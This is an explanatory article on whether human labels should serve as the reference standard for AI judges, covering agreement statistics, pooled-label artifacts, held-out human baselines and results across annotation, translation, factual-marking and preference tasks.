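# Whether human labels should be the reference standard when AI judges match or exceed human agreement

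## AI judges, human labels and how agreement is measured

An AI judge is a language model that scores the output of another AI system or picks the better of two outputs. Developers use AI judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and they usually validate a judge by counting how often its verdicts match people's. The labels treated as correct in this check are called the reference standard. For a long time, researchers used human labels as that standard with little debate. On some tasks, however, judges now match the human majority more often than individual people match each other, so when a judge and a person disagree, it is no longer obvious that the judge is wrong.

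Suppose three people compare two chatbots' answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan: two prefer answer A and one prefers answer B. An AI judge also picks A. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, so human-human agreement on this item is one third, while the judge agrees with two of the three people. The judge therefore agrees with people twice as often as they agree with each other, even though it only cast the same vote as two of them. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) use this pattern of votes in an appendix to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* to caution readers about their own headline result. The count also doesn't show why the third person disagreed. That person may have misread answer B or may want something else from an answer.

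### What human labels are for

A human label is one person's recorded score or choice for one item. Developers use these labels to evaluate models. For example, on Chatbot Arena, a public website that Zheng and colleagues built, a user asks two anonymous models a question and votes for the better reply. The site collected around 30,000 votes in its first month.

Developers also train models on human labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those choices, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn high predicted scores. AI judges are now used in both evaluation and training, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) notes that they are also used to produce data sets. If the reference standard is wrong, a judge tuned to it can pass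 the error on to the models it helps to train.

It made sense to check early AI judges against people, because open-ended questions have no answer key. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE score a text by its overlap with a reference text, which works badly when many different answers would be good. Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation the gold standard for preferences and proposed GPT-4 as a surrogate for it, so it was natural to compare GPT-4's judgments with human ones.

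Researchers treated human labels as the reference standard before language models existed. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, describe how political scientists compared earlier text-analysis software with hand-coded texts and blamed the algorithm when agreement was low. Nakamura et al. consider this reasonable for its time, when people presumed that a human reader came closer to the meaning of a text than any algorithm could.

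### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the number of items on which two raters give the same label, divided by the total number of items. It is easy to understand but hard to compare across studies, because raters sometimes match by chance. Two raters guessing at random match half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. Chance agreement also rises when most items have the same label. If people label 95 of 100 chatbot replies safe, a judge that labels every reply safe regardless of content agrees with them 95% of the time.

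Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write A_o for the observed agreement and A_e for the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater uses each label. Then

κ = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and a kappa of 0 is no better than chance. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey of agreement measures, Artstein and Poesio give the example of two raters who sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. Both say "statement" on 20 utterances and "request" on 50, so they agree on 70%. One rater uses "statement" for 30 utterances and the other for 40, so they would agree on 54% by chance (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6). Kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. For the judge that calls every reply safe, chance agreement is 0.95, the same as its actual agreement, so kappa is zero.

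Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if labels were assigned at random from the pool of all labels given. Alpha works for any number of raters and for incomplete data. It can also count 4 against 5 on a five-point scale as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two people label ten items 0 or 1 and match on six, so D_o is 0.400. Their 20 labels include 14 zeros and 6 ones, and two labels drawn at random from that pool differ 44.2% of the time, so D_e is 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.400/0.442, or 0.095, which means that their 60% agreement is barely better than chance.

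### Reliability and validity

All of these measures capture reliability, the consistency of labels across raters or repetitions. Validity is whether the labels measure what they are meant to measure. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity, since two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. Chehbouni and colleagues explain the difference by type of error. Random error lowers reliability by making labels inconsistent, but systematic error biases labels in one direction, and raters who share the bias still agree. For example, if people and a judge both reward long answers for being long, their labels will show high agreement despite the bias.

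Chehbouni and colleagues say that early studies of AI judges relied on convergent validity, in which a new measure is trusted because it correlates with an established one. That argument works only if the established measure is valid, and they doubt that human labels always are. They also doubt that people and AI judges are always given the same task. Their example is SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. The original raters saw five summaries at once and scored fluency from 1 to 5, using a definition based on well-written, grammatical sentences. Later studies gave AI judges a different definition of fluency or none, showed them summaries one at a time or in pairs, and used scales as different as 1 to 3 and 1 to 100. These differences make a high correlation between human and AI scores hard to interpret.

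A judge can also be steady without measuring what it should. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges with small edits to texts. A valid judge should change its verdict when an edit changes the relevant meaning and ignore the edit otherwise. At a setting where all seven were steady, the judges scored 0.945 for ignoring irrelevant edits but only 0.319 for responding to relevant ones. Human annotators had decided which way each edit should move the verdict, so this test of validity still relies on human labels, though for a much narrower question than which text is better.

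### The MT-Bench result of 2023

The claim that AI judges agree with people as often as people agree with each other goes back to Zheng and colleagues. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, spread evenly over eight categories, including writing, roleplay, maths and coding. Six models answered them, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which was not trained as an assistant. Fifty-eight people compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. Most were graduate students, whom the paper calls experts because they were more skilled than average crowd workers.

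Measured agreement depends heavily on how ties are handled. People could vote for a tie but were asked to do so sparingly. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, because AI judges tend to favour answers in a certain position. Where its two verdicts conflicted, Zheng and colleagues counted a tie. They reported agreement both with and without ties.

| | GPT-4 with a person | One person with another | Random guessing |
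|---|---|---|---|
| First question, ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| First question, ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Follow-up, ties left out | 85% | 82% | 50% |
| Follow-up, ties included | 66% | 67% | 33% |

The often-quoted figures of 85% agreement between GPT-4 and humans and 81% among humans are correct, but they cover only the first question and leave out ties. This removes about a third of the comparisons, including every one on which GPT-4 reversed itself when the order of the answers changed. With ties included, GPT-4's lead shrinks to three points on the first question and becomes a one-point deficit on the follow-up. The 81% is also based on only 479 pairs of votes, so its margin of error would be about three and a half points either way even if the pairs were independent. These results are decent evidence of rough parity where both sides had a clear preference, but weak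 evidence that GPT-4 judged better than people, and the paper's abstract claims only the same level of agreement.

The mix of models also affects the percentages. Agreement between GPT-4 and people ranged from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for lopsided pairs, so including weak models can raise a study's average. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reanalysed the 761 comparisons with at least two human votes, keeping ties and correcting for chance. People agreed with each other (alpha 0.478) more than GPT-4 agreed with them (0.396), but both values are far below 0.8, the usual threshold for good agreement. Of the 761 comparisons, 599 had only two human votes, too few to show what a larger panel would have preferred.

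When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's reasoning. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of the original votes were probably careless mistakes. But people saw no equally fluent argument for the other side, so the 34% measures the persuasiveness of GPT-4's reasoning as well as errors in the original votes.

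Maths questions allow a stricter check because they have right answers. In 20 trials on ten maths questions, GPT-4 with its default instructions accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times. When given a reference solution, it still did so three times. In one case, it judged two chatbots' answers about the price of some books. It repeated one chatbot's total of $295 and declared that answer correct, although it could work out the correct total of $280 when asked the question separately.

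GPT-4 has long been superseded as a judge. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and found that pooling several people's labels into one can make a judge look better than it is. Papers still treat agreement close to the human level as a reason to rely on a judge. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.71 between its judge and people and 0.76 between people, and treats the two as about equal. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) takes a similar result as support for letting its judges score a whole benchmark.

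### Three answers to who is right

Nakamura and colleagues point out that when a model and a human label disagree, the model may be wrong, the human label may be wrong, or the text and instructions may allow more than one defensible label. An agreement score cannot distinguish these cases, because the truth is usually unknown. How one interprets a judge that beats human agreement depends on which labels one thinks should count as correct.

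The traditional view is that human labels should remain the standard. Preference labels record what people prefer, so people have the final say, and a judge that disagrees with them is wrong however good its reasons. On this view, the judge that picked answer A only predicted the majority well. It could not have been better than the people, because their choices define "better". The drawback is that a label someone chose through inattention also counts as correct.

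Another answer is to measure both people and judges against a latent truth, meaning a correct label for each item that nobody observes directly. Every rater reports this label with some error, and a statistical model estimates each rater's accuracy from the pattern of answers. Suppose three people are each right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone votes. If they vote A, A and B, the probability that A is better is 70%. An equally accurate judge that also votes A raises it to about 84% if its errors are independent of theirs. If the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the people, its vote adds less. On this view, a judge can be more accurate than people, but only on items that have a correct label.

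Some items may have no single correct label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating task indeterminate when ambiguity, or principled disagreement among raters, leaves more than one correct rating. Raters may reasonably differ over whether a longer answer is more helpful, or whether a remark is toxic in a given culture. If both etiquette answers serve the user well, neither the judge nor the dissenting person made a mistake, and a pooled label of "A" doesn't show that B was just as good. Researchers would then have to compare the judge with the whole range of reasonable labels. The appropriate reference standard can also differ between items. MT-Bench includes both a question with one correct answer, the value of 4x³ − 9x − 14 at x = 2, and a request for an engaging blog post about a trip to Hawaii.

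## Why beating human agreement can be an effect of the comparison

Researchers who report that an AI judge beats human-human agreement have often compared the judge with a pooled label, such as the majority vote of three people, but compared people with each other one at a time. Pooling cancels out some individual mistakes, so a pooled label is easier to agree with than one person's label. This can make a judge look better than people when it is only as good as they are, or slightly worse.

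### The arithmetic of pooled labels

Suppose every item has two possible labels, one of them correct, and each person picks the correct one 80% of the time, independently of everyone else. Two people agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so they agree on 68% of items.

If three people each choose between two labels and are independently right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. All three are right on 51.2% of items, and exactly two are right on another 38.4%. A fourth independent rater who is also right 80% of the time agrees with that majority on only about 74% of items. Both are right on about 71.7% and both are wrong on about 2.1%.

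The calculation is the same whether the fourth rater is a person or an AI judge. With a judge, researchers could report that it agrees with people 74% of the time while people agree with each other 68% of the time, even though the judge is exactly as accurate as each person. Even a judge that is right only 75% of the time, less often than anyone on the panel, would match the majority on about 70% of items. Larger panels widen the gap. A judge as accurate as each person would match a majority of five on about 77% of items.

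Real raters don't make independent mistakes, so the size of the effect varies. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports that pooling either the human or the model labels raised agreement on texts that three people had coded. Replacing the individual coders' labels with their majority vote raised the average alpha between a model and people by 0.08. Pooling the labels of several models and comparing the result with individual people raised it by 0.07.

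*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) has a typical example, in which people and an AI judge chose the more persuasive of two arguments. Pairs of people agreed 56% of the time, while the judge agreed with the human majority 72% of the time. But on average 65% of the people voted with the majority on each item, which is a fairer figure to compare with the judge's 72%. The judge's lead then falls from 16 points to 7, and the comparison used only about 50 pairs of arguments, too few to rule out chance.

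### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

The same arithmetic shows that human-human agreement doesn't limit how accurate a judge can be. A perfect judge would match a single person's label 80% of the time, because the person is wrong on the other 20%, while two people would match each other only 68% of the time. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out that we can observe how often raters agree with each other but not how often they match the true label.

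Many researchers treated human-human agreement as an upper limit for machine learning. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested this belief with simulations. Two simulated annotators sorted items into two classes. Each item had a number x, and each annotator put it in the first class with probability 1/(1 + e^−x), or about 73% of the time when x = 1. A simple statistical model then learned from 1,000 of their labels, half from each annotator. On new items, the annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, but the model agreed with them at about 0.35. The model had learned the pattern and always gave the more likely label, whereas the annotators' choices were partly random.

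In a second set of simulations, Richie and colleagues gave the annotators different thresholds for the first class. This helped the model, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. The researchers also made the annotators more consistent, hid some of the information from the model and added noise to its answers. The model still beat human-human agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations they tried. In all eight exceptions, the model lacked information that the annotators used. Richie and colleagues also cite 20 real systems from six earlier papers that had beaten human-human agreement. A judge's lead can be genuine, but the usual comparison cannot distinguish that from the effect of pooling.

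### Comparing the judge with a held-out person

The held-out human baseline scores people against the same easier target as the judge. Researchers remove each person from the panel in turn, pool the others' labels, and measure how well the removed person matches the pool. They then compare the result with the judge's score. With four people who are each right 80% of the time, a held-out person matches the majority of the other three on 74% of items. An equally accurate judge also matches that majority on 74% of items, so its apparent lead disappears.

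The pool should exclude the person's own vote, because including it would make people look too good. On a panel of three, a person matches the majority 84% of the time when their own vote counts toward it. But holding out one of three people leaves only two labels, which cancel out very little noise.

Researchers can also avoid pooling by comparing the judge with each person separately and averaging the results. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) recommends this for most tasks without a known correct answer. Its example is a news site that wants to filter comments. Missing a comment that 90% of raters would remove seems worse than missing one that 60% would remove, but scoring against the majority label counts the two mistakes equally. Scoring against individual raters counts the first more heavily.

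Resnick and colleagues also propose a measure called rater equivalence, which is the smallest number of people whose combined label does better than the judge. In the example above, one person matches another 68% of the time, and the majority label of three people matches a further person 74% of the time. A judge that matched individual people 73% of the time would therefore have a rater equivalence of three.

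Published validations often mix these methods. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, the judge's validity scores had a kappa of 0.82 with the pooled label of five experts, while kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. The judge was at the bottom of the human range even though a pooled label is easier to match than one expert's labels. The paper provides better evidence by comparing the judge with individual experts, which gave kappas from 0.66 to 0.88, overlapping the range among the experts themselves.

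### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the held-out comparison into a statistical test of whether a judge can replace human raters. It works as follows:

1. At least three people and the judge label the same random sample of items. Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough.
2. The researchers set one person aside. For each item, they calculate what share of the remaining people gave the same label as the judge, and what share gave the same label as the excluded person. For numerical ratings, they use the distance between ratings instead.
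3. They count how often the judge did at least as well as the excluded person, and how often the person did at least as well as the judge. A tie counts for both.
4. They subtract a cost allowance from the person's share, because a judge is cheaper than a person. The judge wins against this person if its own share is then significantly higher.
5. They repeat this for every person and correct for the number of tests. The winning rate is the proportion of people the judge beats, and a judge passes if it is at least 0.5.

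Calderon and colleagues suggest a cost allowance of 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. These allowances are large enough for a judge to win a comparison despite doing slightly worse than the person. Suppose that on 100 items the judge is closer to the rest of the panel on 10, an expert is closer on 15, and they tie on 75. The judge did at least as well on 85% of items and the expert on 90%, but the allowance lowers the expert's figure to 70%, so the judge wins. Passing the test can therefore justify using a judge to save money, but it does not show that the judge is better than people. For studies that claim the judge is better, Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of zero and known correct answers.

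Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten data sets, and at least one model passed with some form of prompting on every data set except MT-Bench. However, the results depended heavily on the allowance. When they varied it for four of the models, all four failed on all but one data set at allowances below 0.05.

Label imbalance can also help a poor judge pass. In SummEval, the collection of rated news summaries, the majority score for consistency is 5 out of 5 on 89% of items. Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave fives about as often and passed on this criterion, although its ratings across all four criteria correlated only 0.12 with human ratings. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

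More fundamentally, the test scores judges on agreement with the panel, whether or not the panel is right. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with discrete labels, a judge that always predicts the panel's majority vote gets the best possible score. This judge ties with a held-out person who voted with the majority, and matches more of the remaining people than a held-out person who didn't. If a wrong label leads by at least two votes, a judge that gives the correct label does worse on that item than anyone who voted with the majority.

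The original test also requires the same people to label all the items, which rarely happens when many people each label only a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The test repeatedly draws a sample of items and a few human labels for each, usually three. It then replaces one of the human labels with the judge's and measures how alpha changes. By default, a judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error.

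Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. In many of these cases, adding the judge increased the panel's agreement. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because below that there is too little human agreement for a judge to preserve.

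### Three software-engineering benchmarks

He and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline matters. They reanalysed three published benchmarks, using scores from the judge that each original study had found best. The first benchmark contains 1,163 summaries of Java and Python code, with three human ratings each and GPT-4-turbo as the judge. The second contains 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes. Six people rated how well each message described what had changed and why, and GPT-4 was the judge. In the third, nine computer science students rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code, and Mistral Large was the judge.

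He and colleagues used the median human rating as the pooled label and calculated three gaps between people and the judge, each positive when people did better. The raw gap, which is the usual comparison, is human-human agreement minus the judge's agreement with the pooled label. The matched gap replaces human-human agreement with the held-out human baseline. The pairwise gap is the average alpha between two people minus the average alpha between the judge and one person, so it uses no pooled label.

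| | People with each other | Judge with pooled label | Held-out human baseline | Pairwise gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries: content | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 | +0.25 |
| Java summaries: conciseness | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.56 | +0.13 |
| Java summaries: fluency | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.52 | +0.31 |
| Python summaries: content | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.75 | +0.12 |
| Python summaries: conciseness | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.54 | +0.20 |
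| Python summaries: fluency | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.56 | +0.16 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 | +0.17 |
| Commit messages: why | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 | +0.04 |
| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 | +0.07 |

The usual comparison sets the judge's agreement with the median of the human raters against the raters' agreement with each other. By that measure, the judge beats people on why a change was made (0.75 against 0.69) and on readability (0.28 against 0.23). It loses on both when each person is also compared with the median of the other raters. For why a change was made, which was rated on commit messages, GPT-4's average alpha was 0.65 with an individual rater and 0.75 with the median of all six. People gain about as much from pooling, going from 0.69 with each other to 0.78 with the median of the rest. On this criterion, GPT-4 agreed with the raters nearly as well as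 a person did, but not better.

People also lead in all nine pairwise comparisons, although the difference for readability could be due to chance. The three-person panels for code summaries are too small for pooling to help much, so the held-out baseline there is only slightly above ordinary human-human agreement. This doesn't affect the pairwise gaps, which are also large for the summaries.

He and colleagues then tested three newer models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8), along with CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, which each combine several AI assessments. None was consistently better than the older judges. Each agreed with the pooled label more closely than the original judge did in at most four of the nine comparisons. The three newer models scored between 0.60 and 0.64 on why a change was made, below GPT-4's 0.75 and the held-out baseline of 0.78. They scored between 0.17 and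 0.19 on readability, where the baseline was 0.40.

These scores may understate what the newer models can do. He and colleagues reused the original studies' prompts word for word, and alpha is lower when a judge uses the rating scale differently from people, even if it ranks the items in a similar order. GPT-5.5's alpha for the conciseness of Java summaries was −0.01, perhaps more because of how it used the scale or understood conciseness than because it read the summaries poorly.

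CodeVisionary was the main exception. In this method, several AI agents each write an assessment and then negotiate a score. It roughly matched the held-out baseline on the conciseness of summaries. CodeVisionary scored 0.52 on readability and SE-Jury scored 0.46, both above the baseline of 0.40, but neither lead was statistically significant in the main analysis.

### Why judges seem to win on disputed items

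An overall score can also hide large differences between clear and disputed items. In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed grouping items by how strongly people agree and comparing the judge with people within each group. In one of their data sets, MNLI, each item has five human labels for whether one sentence follows from another. Overall, Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement with the human majority had an alpha of 0.72, slightly above the 0.70 among people. On the 58% of items where all five human labels matched, however, Claude's alpha was 0.83, below the 1.00 among people. On the 16% with the most disagreement, it was 0.37, above the 0.04 among people.

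Elangovan and colleagues also showed that a judge needs no skill to gain such a lead. They simulated two human labels per item and added a third rater who labelled at random. When enough of the items were disputed, the random rater seemed to agree with the humans more than the humans agreed with each other. If there are only two possible labels and two people disagree on an item, any third label matches exactly one of them. On a set of such items, the two people agree with each other 0% of the time and with the third rater 50% of the time on average, even if that rater flips a coin.

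The held-out baseline doesn't solve this problem. Researchers call an item disputed when the people on the panel label it differently, and some of those differences are random mistakes. Choosing these items therefore lowers the measured agreement among those same people. The choice doesn't depend on the judge's labels, so it doesn't lower the judge's score in the same way.

He and colleagues tested for this selection effect by putting a person in the judge's place. On summaries where all three raters differed, GPT-4-turbo appeared far better than people at scoring content. Its alpha with the pooled label was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the held-out baseline was close to zero. The researchers then made one of the three raters the judge and used only the other two to decide which summaries were disputed. This human judge led the other two by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. On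 the same summaries, against the same two raters, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30. Its original lead was therefore not evidence that it judged disputed summaries better than a person would.

The commit messages had six raters, which allowed another check. Half of the messages were disputed on the question of why a change was made. On these, GPT-4 scored 0.63, compared with 0.40 among people and 0.57 for the held-out baseline. He and colleagues then let three raters decide which messages were disputed and used the other three to evaluate GPT-4, averaging over all 20 ways of dividing the panel. GPT-4's lead shrank to 0.03. On the messages that the full panel had disputed, it kept a small but significant lead of 0.07 over individual raters.

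Selection also distorts the comparison at the high-agreement end. When researchers choose items because everyone agreed, human-human agreement is perfect by definition, so a judge can match people but never beat them. He and colleagues corrected for this by holding out one person and using only the remaining raters to decide which items were clear. The held-out person's alpha on clear commit messages then fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for what had changed and 0.76 for why. GPT-4 was still significantly worse than people on both. On readability, however, Mistral Large's shortfall on clear items fell from 0.27 to 0.13 and was no longer significant. Grouping items by agreement helps show where a judge fails, but the gaps between judges and people at both ends need this kind of control.

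### What a lead would still mean

Some leads may survive these corrections. When He and colleagues scored CodeVisionary and each held-out student against the same eight remaining students, CodeVisionary's lead on readability grew to 0.16 and became significant. It predicted the other students' ratings better than a typical student did, so it could reasonably replace one of them. That doesn't mean it was a better judge of readability. The students agreed with each other at an alpha of only 0.23, and He and colleagues don't treat a score above the human level as evidence of more accurate judgment.

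On tasks with a correct answer, beating the held-out baseline would show that a judge is more accurate than a person if the judge's mistakes were independent of people's. In the example with people who are right 80% of the time, a held-out person matches the majority of three on 74% of items. A judge with independent mistakes would have to be right about 88% of the time to match that majority on 80%.

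This inference fails without independence. Resnick and colleagues describe human labels that are right 90% of the time and a classifier that matches them on 90% of items. The classifier could be perfect, differing from the labels only where they are wrong. It could also be right only 80% of the time, if it repeats all of the human mistakes and adds as many of its own. Even a fair comparison can rank the better judge second. A judge that always predicted the majority of three would match it on every item but be right only 89.6% of the time. A judge that was always right would match that majority on only 89.6% of items.

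## Tasks on which AI judges match or exceed individual people

Some studies compare an AI judge with people one at a time, because pooled labels can favour the judge. In these studies, the best models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other on several tasks. The evidence is strongest for classifying texts, scoring translations and marking factual answers. The evidence is more mixed for preferences and safety labels, which matter most for AI alignment because they are used in training and safety testing.

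### Classifying political texts

Nakamura and colleagues repeated text-classification tasks from 14 published political science studies. Each task is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning or concerns fiscal policy. For each task, they drew 100 texts at random and gave the same written instructions to 13 language models and three human coders. The models ranged from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

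The coders agreed well on negative campaigning (alpha 0.87) but no better than chance on emotive rhetoric (−0.02). Nakamura and colleagues therefore split the tasks into two groups of seven, one above an alpha of about 0.4 and one below.

| | People with each other | Models with people, except Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| More reliable tasks | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Less reliable tasks | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

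On the more reliable tasks, the best models matched the coders and the weaker ones did worse. On the less reliable tasks, all 12 models did at least slightly better than a typical coder. Richie and colleagues' simulations showed that a model can beat human-human agreement just by being more consistent, so this lead doesn't require a better understanding of the texts.

Models and people also had trouble with the same texts. The researchers held out one coder at a time and called a text clear if the other two agreed on it. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched the held-out coder on about 89% of clear texts but only 66% of the rest. The models disagreed more with each other on texts the coders disagreed on. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that ambiguous texts and instructions cause much of the disagreement, and found that clearer instructions reduced it on one task. This pattern helps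 identify hard texts, but it doesn't show whether the models or the coders labeled them correctly.

The human benchmark was fairly weak. The three coders were the authors, all PhD students with training in political science. They did no practice coding together and never discussed difficult cases, because the models could not do so. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. They also used GPT-5.5 to help write the instructions from the published articles, so the wording may suit language models.

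They addressed some of these concerns by using detailed instructions from three other studies. On a task about nostalgic rhetoric, GPT-5.5 agreed with the original coders at an alpha of 0.54 and Gemma 3 27B at 0.57, compared with 0.56 among the coders themselves. On a task with 12 categories of political violence in Pakistan, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original labels at 0.64 and 0.67, while the three authors averaged 0.46. That task had one original label per text, so nobody could measure agreement among its original coders.

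Five specialists with doctorates also labelled texts from two of the 14 tasks, 20 texts per task. On the texts where the models agreed most, the specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time and with both the authors and the models about 90% of the time. On the texts where the models agreed least, the specialists agreed with each other 60% of the time and with both the authors and the models about 56% of the time. The models were about as close to the specialists as the authors were, although the sample was very small.

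The result also depends on which people the model is compared with. Nakamura and colleagues recruited 165 crowd workers and gave each 20 texts from one task. Crowd workers agreed with the authors much less than recent models did. They matched the specialists on only 68% of the easier texts, but did better than the models on the harder ones (66% against 56%). A model that outperforms crowd workers may still do no better than attentive graduate students.

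### Scoring translations

Automatic metrics for machine translation are designed to score translations as people would. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) ranked human evaluators alongside these metrics, using data mainly from an annual translation conference. They took one human evaluator's scores as the reference and measured how well the other evaluators and the metrics reproduced them. An evaluator could be several raters who each scored part of the test set. They ensured that no rater belonged to two evaluators, because that would have inflated human agreement.

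The reference scores came from experienced annotators who used a detailed scoring method called MQM. One measure was how well an evaluator put whole translation systems in the same order as the reference. The other was how well it ordered different translations of the same passage. Three comparisons show how much the results varied:

| Test set | Human, systems | Metric, systems | Human, passages | Metric, passages |
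|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 (MetricX-23-XXL) | 92.6% | 92.3% | 61.1% | 59.3% |
| Chinese to English, 2023 (GEMBA-MQM) | 95.5% | 93.2% | 51.7% | 52.8% |
| English to Spanish, 2024 (GEMBA-ESA) | 80.1% | 85.7% | 63.8% | 67.7% |

The two GEMBA metrics prompt a general-purpose language model, so they are AI judges in the usual sense, while MetricX was trained on human ratings of translations. The human evaluators in the first two rows used the same method as the reference, and the one in the third used a simpler method. Human evaluators' scores also varied, with another evaluator on the 2022 test set scoring 94.5% on systems but only 55.6% on passages. In the 2023 and 2024 data, most human evaluators ranked below several metrics, and the overall findings held when the researchers used other human evaluators as the reference.

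Proietti and colleagues nevertheless think it is premature to claim human parity. The passage measure favours metrics, which give finely graded scores, over people, who choose from a few fixed values. Some of the human scores may also have been poor. On the 2023 English-to-German test set, which had only 145 passages, most human evaluators did no better at ranking systems than BLEU, the old measure based on word overlap. The tests may also be too easy. A metric that assesses only fluency ranked level with a human evaluator on systems and higher on passages, so the tests don't show whether an evaluator notices changes in meaning.

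Proietti and colleagues also note that a metric could outrank a person either because it judges translations better or because it more closely matches the habits of the particular raters who produced the reference. They point to another research team that reached exceptionally high agreement by tuning a metric to the raters. Using a single human evaluator as the reference avoids the pooling effect, but it rewards a metric for reproducing that evaluator's quirks.

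### Marking answers to factual questions

Some judging tasks depend less on taste. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) asked 54 models to score a system's answers against known correct answers. An answer scored 1 if it fully addressed the question, 0.5 if it covered part of it, and 0 if it failed or contradicted the facts. Three expert annotators also scored each of the 1,994 answers. Unlike the political science coders, they had been trained and had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot phase. Kappa between pairs of annotators averaged 0.801.

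Han and colleagues first selected the 36 models whose scores correlated at 0.80 or higher with the average human score. They then calculated each model's average kappa with the individual annotators and compared it with the human average. They called 23 models human-like because their kappas were within one standard deviation of the human average, and four super-consistent because their kappas, which ranged from 0.804 to 0.813, were more than one standard deviation above it.

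Han and colleagues offer two explanations for the super-consistent judges. These models may identify the right score more reliably than any one person. Or they may oversimplify, following the majority view and missing the subtleties that lead people to disagree for good reasons. The researchers say they cannot distinguish between these explanations using their benchmark. They suggest testing the judges on artificial examples with unambiguous answers and checking whether the judges agree with domain experts.

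The best judge scored only 0.012 above the human average, and each judge's score was averaged over two prompts, which can cancel out some random error. The boundary between the groups is also somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on how much just three annotators vary. GPT-4.5, with a kappa of 0.806, counted as human-like, while another model with 0.804 counted as super-consistent.

Agreement didn't consistently rise with general ability either. Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, had a kappa of 0.811, while the much newer GPT-5 chat model reached only 0.720. GPT-5 may have marked more strictly than the annotators or used the half mark differently, and either would lower its kappa even if its scores were defensible. The study is good evidence that many models can mark factual answers about as consistently as trained people, but it doesn't show that the top four are more accurate.

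### Preferences between answers

Preference labels have no answer key, and people agree on them much less. Omar and colleagues tested judges on MultiPref, a collection of human preferences between chatbot replies, by replacing one of three human labels with the judge's. Alpha among the human labels was 0.28. It rose to 0.33 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge but fell to 0.24 with GPT-5.6 Terra. On chatbot preferences, then, only some current judges agree with human raters as well as the raters agree with each other.

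Human alpha ranged from 0.01 to 0.12 for preferences between generated images, videos or speech clips, below the minimum of 0.2 that Omar and colleagues recommend for their test.

Results on persuasiveness conflict. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the judge agreed with the remaining people at least as often as a held-out person did in 84.1% of comparisons. However, ties counted in the judge's favour, and alpha among the people was only 0.118. Omar and colleagues used a different persuasion data set, on which people agreed more, with an alpha of 0.31. Each of the 11 judges lowered agreement, to between 0.01 and 0.18, and none passed the test.

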